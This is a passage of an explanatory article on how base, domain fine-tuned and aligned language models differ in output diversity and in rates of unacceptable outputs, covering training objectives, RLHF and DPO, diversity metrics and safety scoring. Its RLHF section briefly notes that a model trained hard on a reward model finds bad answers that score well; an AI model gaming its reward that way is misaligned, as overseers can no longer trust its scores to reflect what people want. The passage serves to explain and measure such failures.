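# Base, fine-tuned and aligned language models: output diversity and the risk of unacceptable outputs

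## The three kinds of model and what each is trained to do

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers first train the network to predict the next fragment in a very large corpus of web pages, books and code. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Any later training is called post-training. Further training on material from one field, such as medicine or law, produces a domain fine-tuned model. Training the model to give answers that people approve of or that follow written rules produces an aligned model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

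Base, fine-tuned and aligned models differ in output diversity, which is how much their answers to the same prompt vary. They also differ in how often they produce unacceptable outputs, which are answers that are harmful, abusive, dangerously false or compliant with a harmful request. Both differences come from the quantity that each kind of model is trained to increase or decrease.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

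The fragments are called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe a small Chinese and English model, Index-1.9B, with a vocabulary of 65,029 tokens. At every step, then, the network puts out 65,029 probabilities that add up to one. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

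$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of the answer so far. Because each step is a random draw, the same prompt can give a different answer every time.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The sampler raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At $T = 1$, three candidate tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% keep those probabilities. At $T = 0.5$ they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at $T = 2$ they become 47%, 33% and 19%. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100% and the output becomes deterministic. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 16 models continue English and Czech texts. They considered a temperature of 1 to best reflect a model's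 natural variability. At zero, some of their models repeated one Czech sentence or paragraph indefinitely.

Base and aligned models differ in the probabilities they assign to tokens. Temperature is a sampler setting and doesn't change what the model has learned. It can sharpen or flatten the distribution, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same, and an answer with almost no probability remains rare at any temperature that still gives readable text.

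### Base models: matching the frequencies in the text

Pretraining adjusts the network to lower a single number, the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the corpus, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Averaged over $N$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "The doctor prescribed" occurs 100 times in a corpus, followed by "antibiotics" 60 times, "rest" 30 times and "leeches" 10 times. Each set of predictions below is shown with its average loss over these 100 cases, calculated with natural logarithms.

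| Antibiotics | Rest | Leeches | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.898 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.099 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 1.212 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite |

The lowest loss belongs to the model that copies the frequencies. Betting heavily on the most common word does worse here than having no opinion at all, because the loss is so large in the 40 cases where something else came next. This holds for any set of frequencies. If $p$ is the distribution in the data and $q$ the model's, the average loss splits into two parts:

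$$\mathcal{L}(q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data, so training cannot lower it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

So a perfectly trained base model would prescribe leeches one time in ten. The loss doesn't measure whether leeches are good advice. Training pushes real models towards matching the corpus in this way, but they only approximate it because most prompts never occur word for word in the corpus and the network has to generalise from similar ones.

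A base model makes an awkward assistant because it is trained to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. Lambert also gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and 2009's place in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which went through post-training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

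### Domain fine-tuned models: the same loss on narrower data

Continued pretraining is one of two common ways to specialise a model. The developer keeps the same training method but uses case reports or court judgments instead of the open web, and the model's probabilities move towards the frequencies in the new text. If modern case reports hardly ever mention leeches, the 10% probability falls.

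Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with example answers. For a prompt $x$ with the example answer $y^\star(x)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \pi(y^\star(x) \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over the training prompts. This is the pretraining loss again. The practical difference, as Lambert explains, is that developers mask the prompt, so that only the tokens of the answer count and the model does not learn to write users' questions. They also take smaller steps. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

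Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may use the same loss, but the difference in their data matters a great deal. A web corpus holds many continuations of similar openings, while an SFT dataset often holds exactly one answer per prompt. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that a model able to represent any probability distribution would minimise the loss on such a dataset by giving each example answer a probability of one. A short training run with small steps would usually stop well before that point, but it would still move the model towards it.

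Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA) to save memory. A network stores most of what it has learned in large matrices of numbers. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it to give $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. LoRA restricts how the model can change, but it has no loss of its own and works with SFT, continued pretraining or the preference methods below.

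### Aligned models: raising the score of the model's own answers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, start from a mismatch. Predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their remedy at OpenAI, InstructGPT, set the pattern for most of what came later. It has three steps:

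1. Contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the team ran SFT on GPT-3 with about 13,000 training prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. With rankings for 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.
3. The SFT model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

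The combination of the last two steps is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual reward model turns comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their scores $r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

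Training the reward model means choosing scores that make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The language model then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This is the average reward of the answers the model itself produces, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the distribution it started with. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained hard enough to maximize its score will find bad answers that score well. In this form, which Dierking and colleagues use, a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Lambert and many others multiply the KL term by $\beta$ itself, so a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. This difference makes it easy to misread a results table.

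In pretraining, the KL divergence ties the model to the frequencies in the data. In alignment training, the reward term contains no frequencies. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time. Only that penalty keeps the probability of other answers above zero. The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

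Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. It takes pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

An answer's implied reward is how much more probable it has become since training began, and the loss falls as the chosen answer's reward rises relative to the rejected answer's.

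The choice of pairs also affects how the model behaves. For the chat version of Index-1.9B, Li and colleagues used more than 100,000 pairs, some of them meant to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. They first used refusals written by people as the chosen answers. The SFT model gave these very low probability, and training it towards them raised the refusal rate too far and damaged other abilities. Refusals that the SFT model had written when instructed to refuse taught it to refuse unsafe requests without those side effects.

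Recent recipes add a stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million examples for SFT, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Diagrams still usually show SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning, but actual training no longer always follows that order. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through SFT, then large-scale reinforcement learning, then SFT again on about 800,000 filtered samples, and finally a round of mixed reinforcement learning.

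AI models can also supply the judgements. According to Lambert, one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. He describes human judgements as noisy but not very biased, and AI judgements as consistent but systematically biased. The best-known scheme for AI feedback is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which begins with a written list of principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using one principle after another, and the rewritten answers become SFT data. A model also chooses which of two answers better fits a given principle, and these choices become the preference data.

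An "aligned" model is aligned to the people who supply the judgements used to train it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

### One question, put to each kind of model

No model produced the answers in this illustrative example. A patient types, "I take warfarin for my heart. Is it OK to take ibuprofen for a headache?"

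A base model continues this as if it were the start of a document. If the document is a forum thread, the next lines could be a similar question from a second patient, a correct warning about bleeding, or a stranger's report of having done it for years and feeling fine. The document could also be an exam paper or a page of drug advertising, so repeated samples could be different kinds of text.

A model fine-tuned from a base model on medical literature would more likely write, in the style of a reference work, that anti-inflammatory painkillers raise the risk of bleeding in patients on anticoagulants and that clinicians should avoid the combination or monitor patients who take it. This answer is accurate but written for a doctor. If the same base model were fine-tuned on exam questions instead, it might output the letter of the correct option.

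An aligned model writes a reply addressed to the patient. The reply advises against taking ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees, explains why in one sentence, mentions paracetamol as the usual alternative, lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Ten samples would probably give the same advice in slightly different words.

### Why the categories overlap

Actual models fit these descriptions less neatly. Many domain fine-tuned models did not start as base models in the strict sense, because it is cheaper to start from a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that already follows instructions, and companies that sell access to closed models generally offer only aligned ones for fine-tuning. A publicly released aligned model can also be partly a blend of domain models. Lambert describes a recipe, popular in 2026, in which a laboratory trains separate specialists,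 for mathematics or code for example, and then trains one general model to match each specialist in its own field. Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each drew on more than ten such specialists.

Many developers now end a base model's pretraining with a phase of selected data, often called midtraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) lists question-and-answer and instruction data among the data typically used. According to the survey, noticeably less supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is needed later if as little as 1% of the training samples are instruction data.

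*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives exact figures for the training of the Allen Institute's open model, whose checkpoints from every stage are public. After almost six trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, the base model went through 100 billion tokens of midtraining, of which about 6% were instruction data and 8% were worked reasoning traces. In a test on an earlier version of that mix, including these two kinds of data raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. When the team kept the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat, the model printed them in its output, which broke the automatic reading of its answers and reduced its score on a school mathematics test from 49 to 0. The team therefore removed the markers and joined the turns with blank lines. As a result, users of the finished base model see no sign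 of a chat format, even though it was trained on billions of tokens of assistant-style answers.

Li and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained two versions of one checkpoint through the final phase of pretraining, and the only difference was that one version's training data included 7% instruction data. That version scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (51.21 against 43.75), and more than twice as high on grade-school mathematics problems (28.89 against 12.81). It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene (57.80 against 63.21). In the two models that the team released, the HellaSwag difference went the other way and was larger, so the drop is weak evidence that instruction data makes a model worse at continuing text. The team adds that public reports rarely state whether a base model was trained on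 such data. Both teams measured only ability, so it remains open whether the same few per cent of instruction data also narrows a base model's answers or makes it refuse more.

Assistant-style text can also get into a base model's training data by accident, since the web now contains a lot of it. Milička and colleagues could not rule out that recent base models such as Llama had been trained on the output of other language models. They treated OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example of a base model, comparing it to steel made before the first atomic tests spread fallout.

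Many papers use "base" for whatever model they started from. Dierking and colleagues write $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for their starting models, one of which is GPT-4.1 mini, an aligned OpenAI model. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on data from medicine, law, finance and programming, and report that the "base" model gave no dangerous answers in the first three fields. GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's alignment training, so the study compares an aligned model with the same model after further fine-tuning, and does not show how safe a model is after pretraining alone.

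## How diversity and unacceptable outputs are measured

Researchers usually measure output diversity within a prompt, by sampling a model several times on that prompt, comparing the answers and averaging the result over many prompts. They can also measure diversity across prompts by comparing answers to different prompts, which shows, for instance, whether a model opens every story with the same kind of scene. A model that always gives the same reply to a given question, but tailors that reply to the question, has no diversity within prompts but high diversity across them.

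Entropy separates the two. If $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ the answer, then

$$H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the variation across all answers to all prompts. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the part of that variation that the prompt explains, and the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the part that remains once the prompt is fixed. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Farnia, 2026) estimates the conditional entropy from data with one answer per prompt. The method therefore also works on a training corpus, where most openings have a single continuation, so a model can be compared directly with the text it was trained on.

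### Measures of diversity within a prompt

Lexical measures count word sequences. The simplest divides the number of different sequences by the total number. "Avoid ibuprofen" and "Avoid ibuprofen tonight" contain five words, three of them different, which gives 0.6. Longer answers score lower because common words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) reduces this bias by dividing the number of different sequences, $U$, by the number that $T$ random draws from a vocabulary of size $V$ would produce:

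$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

If tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 65,029, 1,000 draws would give about 992 different tokens and 100,000 draws would give about 51,000. Real text repeats common words far more than random draws do, so the correction is incomplete. Self-BLEU, another lexical measure, scores how much each answer overlaps with the others, so a high score means low diversity.

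Semantic measures rely on an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them serves as the similarity: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, subtract the average cosine over all pairs of $K$ answers from one:

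$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}, \qquad M = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine for answers $i$ and $j$, and $M$ is the number of pairs.

Logical diversity measures how much the answers contradict each other. A classifier trained on natural language inference (NLI) estimates the probability that one sentence implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the second probability from the first and average over both orders. They then subtract the average across all pairs from 1. The result is 0 if all the answers imply one another, 1 if they are logically unrelated and up to 2 if they conflict. "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" and "Ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin" share a topic and nearly all their words, but they should score close to 2. A high score can mean that the answers cover a real range of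 positions or that the model contradicts itself, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

To count clusters, researchers group equivalent answers together and count the groups. For computer programs, equivalence can be tested exactly. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, run every program on the same inputs and treat two as equivalent if all their outputs match. There is no such test for prose. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and described the answers as two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected new metaphors on 12 topics from 15 more recent models and applied three clustering algorithms. One found 22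 to 41 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17 and the last 4 to 23. On 2,150 time metaphors that Jiang, Chai and colleagues had shared, the same algorithms found 42, 5 and 4. None of them found two, but their counts vary so much that any single one is hard to trust.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each of their 750 new time metaphors compared time to. They turned the shares $p_i$ of the labels into an effective number, the exponential of the entropy:

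$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

The effective number of labels is exactly 3 when three labels are equally common. For the metaphors it was 6.23, even though 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, because 132 answers offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that settled on one, it was 1.86.

The branching factor applies the same formula to the model's token probabilities. It averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over the length of an answer and takes the exponential, which gives the effective number of ways to continue at each step. In the earlier example of "The doctor prescribed", with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the entropy is 0.898 and the branching factor is about 2.5. Computing it requires access to the probabilities, and it counts rewordings as branches. Over 100 tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 gives $1.2^{100}$,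 or roughly 80 million, effective answers. Most of them presumably mean the same thing.

The Vendi score discounts near-duplicates without sorting answers into groups. It puts all the pairwise similarities into a matrix, divides by the number of answers and takes the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\;\Rightarrow\;\lambda = 0.9,\ 0.1 \;\Rightarrow\; \exp(-0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log 0.1) \approx 1.38$$

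The eigenvalue of 0.9 represents what the two answers share, and the eigenvalue of 0.1 represents how they differ. The two answers count as about 1.38 fully distinct answers, on a scale where identical answers would count as 1 and unrelated answers as 2.

The Vendi score depends on the sample size. For 16 answers with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair, it is 2.69. The score also reflects structure that the average similarity misses. Suppose 16 answers fall into two groups of eight, identical within each group and unrelated between groups. The average similarity is 0.47 and the Vendi score is 2. If every pair had a similarity of 0.47 instead, the Vendi score would be 7.7. However, Karouzos and colleagues point out that when both measures use the same embeddings, a Vendi score that agrees with the average distance is not independent confirmation of it.

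### Why the measures disagree

A model can express the same idea in many different wordings, so whether its outputs count as diverse can depend on the measure. On creative-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that one Olmo 3 model's EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over post-training, while its embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

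*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Hu, Underwood and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of measures so far. It applied 25 metrics, covering five linguistic dimensions, to 18 models. The models resembled each other in overall meaning but differed in vocabulary, structure and conventions such as how they open and close an answer. Between 2024 and 2026, individual models became more repetitive but not more like one another. Of the 21 metrics on which the distance between models changed significantly, 14 showed an increase. Newer models also differ from older ones in size and architecture, so the trend has more than one possible cause.

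Hu and colleagues also had eight people judge 90 pairs of texts. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with their judgments of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.606 for a method that matches texts sentence by sentence. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.140 with their judgments of similarity in form, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of 90. A study that reports only embedding similarity therefore gives a rough measure of similarity in meaning and very little information about form.

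Superficial variation can also make embeddings understate how repetitive answers are. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), the feedback six models gave on essays was 27–50% more similar than feedback from people. The gap grew to 48–59% once the researchers masked superficial variation. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) addresses this problem by embedding only the keywords of each answer.

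Even a sound measure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, using as their baseline answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this stricter comparison. Human answers are a better baseline. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), two people's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 65.7 on a scale up to 100, and 245 of 253 pairs of different models scored higher.

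### Matching length, temperature and quality

Base and aligned models often write answers of different lengths, and length alone can move an embedding score. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths, which kept the authors and topics constant:

| Embedding model | Average similarity at 10 words | At 150 words |
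|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |

With either of these encoders, a model that started writing longer answers would appear to lose diversity even if its ideas stayed equally varied. With a third encoder, mpnet, similarity stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length, with no consistent trend. Karouzos and colleagues used mpnet, so length is less likely to distort their results than if they had used BGE. The table also shows why raw similarities should not be compared between papers that use different encoders. To remove the effect of length, Liu and Shu compare texts only within the same length band and then average the results across bands.

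Temperature has a larger and more obvious effect. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for their base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature means that any difference comes from the models, not the sampler. But 0.6 also makes the base model less varied than it would be in normal use, so results at both settings are useful. Matching temperatures is now difficult for some models. According to developer guides quoted in spintax.site's *Why AI product descriptions all sound the same* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any non-default temperature, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't support the parameter.

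Quality needs controlling too, since random tokens would top most diversity rankings. Shypula and colleagues count only answers that are both valid and distinct:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\text{number of distinct valid answers}}{K}$$

If four of ten programs crash and the other six show three different behaviours, the score is 0.3. This fraction is sensitive to the number of samples, so the paper also uses a pairwise version. The pairwise version counts a working program and a crashing one as different, so ten programs of which five crash and five behave identically would score 0.56, while ten identical working programs would score 0. The pairwise version for prose avoids this problem by multiplying the quality scores of both texts.

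### Scoring unacceptable outputs

Researchers usually give a model a fixed set of prompts and measure the percentage of its answers that are unacceptable. Prompts written to provoke harmful answers produce far higher rates than everyday questions, so a rate of 5% on such prompts doesn't mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. A model that refuses everything would score zero, so careful tests also measure over-refusal by counting how often the model declines harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

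Keyword scoring is the cheapest way to judge the answers. A program searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts every answer without one as compliance. It therefore counts unusually worded refusals and irrelevant text as harmful answers. The second error especially inflates the measured rates of harmful answers for base models and very small models, which often go off topic.

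A classifier is a network trained on labelled examples to score text, for instance for abusive language. The tester picks the score above which an answer counts as unacceptable. A judge model is a general language model that assesses an answer using the prompt and a written definition of what is unacceptable. It can detect dangerously false answers, which a classifier for abuse can't do, but its verdicts depend on the definition and on what the model learned in training.

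Scoring errors matter most when unacceptable answers are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unacceptable answers and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. A model with a true rate of 20% would get a measured rate of 19.6%. A model with a true rate of 1% would get 2.9%, and about two thirds of its flagged answers would be acceptable. The first model's true rate is 20 times the second's, but its measured rate would be less than seven times as high. An imperfect judge can therefore make alignment training look less effective than it is, unless people recheck the flagged answers.

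### Unfinished texts and requests

To test a chat model's safety, a tester asks for something harmful and sees whether the model complies. This works poorly on a base model, which may continue the request with more questions, as in the earlier example about the capital of France. Such output may be harmless without being a refusal.

Testers give base models completion-style prompts, which are openings of texts whose continuations might be unacceptable, such as the first half of an angry comment about a neighbour. The base model continues the comment, and a classifier scores the continuation for abuse. A chat model given the same half-comment as a user's message may instead ask what the user wants, offer to make the tone calmer or comment on the dispute. A low abuse score would then partly reflect that the chat model did a different task.

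If a base model produces unacceptable outputs for 10% of unfinished texts and an aligned model does so for 1% of requests, these rates do not show a tenfold improvement, because the tests differ in what they ask for and in what counts as a failure. Using one format for both models removes that difference but puts one of them in an unfamiliar situation. Another option is to place a few sample exchanges between a user and an assistant before the request, so that the base model continues in the role of the assistant. However, the examples influence the result, since a good base model will continue politely and carefully if the sample assistant is polite and careful. The most informative design runs both models in both formats and reports all four rates, along with the share of answers that neither comply nor refuse.

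### One answer and many answers

A rate per sample gives the chance that a single answer is unacceptable. If that chance is $p$ and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one unacceptable answer in $n$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 2% of samples are unacceptable, the chance of getting at least one unacceptable output is about 18% in 10 independent samples and 64% in 50. The rate per sample describes the risk to someone who asks once, while the chance over many samples matters to someone who regenerates answers repeatedly or a company whose model handles a million conversations a day. For that company, even a rate of 0.01% means 100 unacceptable answers daily.

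The formula assumes that every prompt carries the same risk, but diversity can affect how risk is spread across prompts. For example, two models might both average a 2% rate of bad answers over 100 prompts. The varied model has a 2% chance of a bad answer on every prompt, while the repetitive model always gives a bad answer on two prompts and never on the other 98. After 50 samples per prompt, the varied model will have produced at least one bad answer on about 64 prompts, and the repetitive model on only two. A fall in diversity could therefore reduce the number of prompts that ever produce a bad answer without changing the rate per sample. The repetitive model's failures are easier to find and fix, but a user who encounters one won't get a better answer by asking again.

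Small tests can miss rare failures. A model that gives bad answers 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving none in 100 samples, so finding none doesn't rule out that rate. A test at temperature zero is even worse at detecting rare failures, because it examines only one answer per prompt.

### When variation is an error

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, proposes that variation is good or bad only relative to the purpose of a task, and distinguishes four contexts:

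| Context | Aim | Variation between answers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Correctness | Unwanted | Different answers to a question with one right answer |
| User-facing | Usefulness and originality | Wanted | The same story idea every time |
| Societal | Fair representation | Wanted | Unspecified characters always belong to the majority group |
| Safety | Robustness | Unwanted | A refusal that disappears when the user rephrases the request |

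Dhingra describes several exceptions to this sorting. Two correct programs may look entirely different as long as they do the same thing. Recommendations should differ between users but consistently suit each user's tastes. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats the factual and creative cases as one calibration problem. On this view, a model should spread its probability over good answers where many exist, and collapsing onto one of them is the same kind of error as a confident falsehood.

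According to Dhingra, current models tend to list several perspectives in one reply instead of taking different positions in different samples. Measures that compare samples from the same prompt would give such a model a low diversity score, even though every reader sees the whole range of perspectives.

For the safety row, every answer must be acceptable, but acceptable answers can differ. Ten refusals worded differently are as safe as ten identical ones, while ten identical harmful answers are uniform but still unsafe. Dhingra's example is the question "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" A good model would never vary on dangerous doses or known drug interactions, but it would offer a range of treatments, from medicines to therapy. A single diversity score for the whole answer doesn't show whether the doses or the treatments are varying.

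## Base models: why their answers vary so much and why some are unacceptable

A base model's answers vary widely and are sometimes unacceptable because pretraining teaches it to continue the writing of a vast number of people, who hold different opinions, write in different styles and are sometimes abusive or wrong. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author who has to work out what each character would do. In their example, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference. The colleague secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm one. A model that couldn't produce selfish characters, angry comments or bad medical advice would be worse at predicting what people write.

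### Many authors in one model

A rough way to write this down is to sort the possible authors of a text into types $a$. The model's answer distribution is then a weighted mixture:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \approx \sum_a P(a \mid x)\,P(y \mid a, x)$$

The formula describes the network's behaviour but not its internal workings, since the network holds no list of authors. It still shows how diversity and risk are connected. Suppose, for example, that a model is given the prompt "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What worked for me was" and continues it as a patient neighbour 70% of the time, as someone who complained to the council 27% of the time and as someone vindictive 3% of the time. If two thirds of the vindictive continuations recommend hurting the dog, 2% of all answers are unacceptable.

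The same weights determine much of the variety. The effective number of author types, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the weights, is 2.03. Removing the vindictive 3% would lower it to 1.81, a loss of about a tenth, and would reduce the rate of unacceptable outputs to zero. Eliminating unacceptable outputs therefore does not require a large loss of diversity in this mixture, though the calculation does not show whether real training can remove one type of author without affecting the others.

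Harmful text makes up a small share of the web, and filtering doesn't remove all of it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label three million pages from three common sources of training text. It classed 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages, 2.1% of the C4 pages and 3.9% of the FineWeb pages as toxic, even though C4 and FineWeb had already gone through keyword filters. "Toxic" here covered hate, disinformation, pornography and the promotion of crime or self-harm. The shares are approximate because the method makes errors. On 491 pages that experts had labelled by hand, it found 79% of the toxic ones, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic.

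An experiment confirms that such text makes a base model more toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The base models became more toxic as the 4chan share increased from 0% to 25%. Since the amount of clean text stayed the same, a shortage of it can't explain the increase. The toxicity also became easier to suppress later, so the most toxic base model did not produce the most toxic finished model.

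A single word can affect what kind of text a base model imitates. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining data began with "Okay". They retrained the 7B model from an earlier checkpoint on ten billion tokens of that data, once unchanged and once with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". They then made both models begin their answers to mathematics problems with "Chicken". The first model solved 2.4% of the problems, and in one case it invented a new problem about chicken nuggets. The second had learned to associate "chicken" with the start of careful reasoning, and it solved 37.2%.

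Because base models imitate so many authors, they are also good at matching a text's style. Milička and colleagues gave each model the first 500 words of a human text and compared its continuation with the real one on several dimensions of style, such as how narrative or informal the writing was. In English, Llama 3.1 405B Base came closest. Its average distance from the real continuation was comparable to the distance between the two halves of the human texts. Aligned models tended to treat the passage as a task, summarising it, rating it or answering questions in it until they were instructed in a system prompt to continue it.

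### Random numbers, games and poems

Wide variation is an advantage in tasks where a predictable answer is a bad one. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 Base, at 8B and 70B, with four aligned versions of the same model. Three were trained with the open Tulu 3 recipe: one with SFT only, one with SFT and DPO, and one with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own Llama-Instruct.

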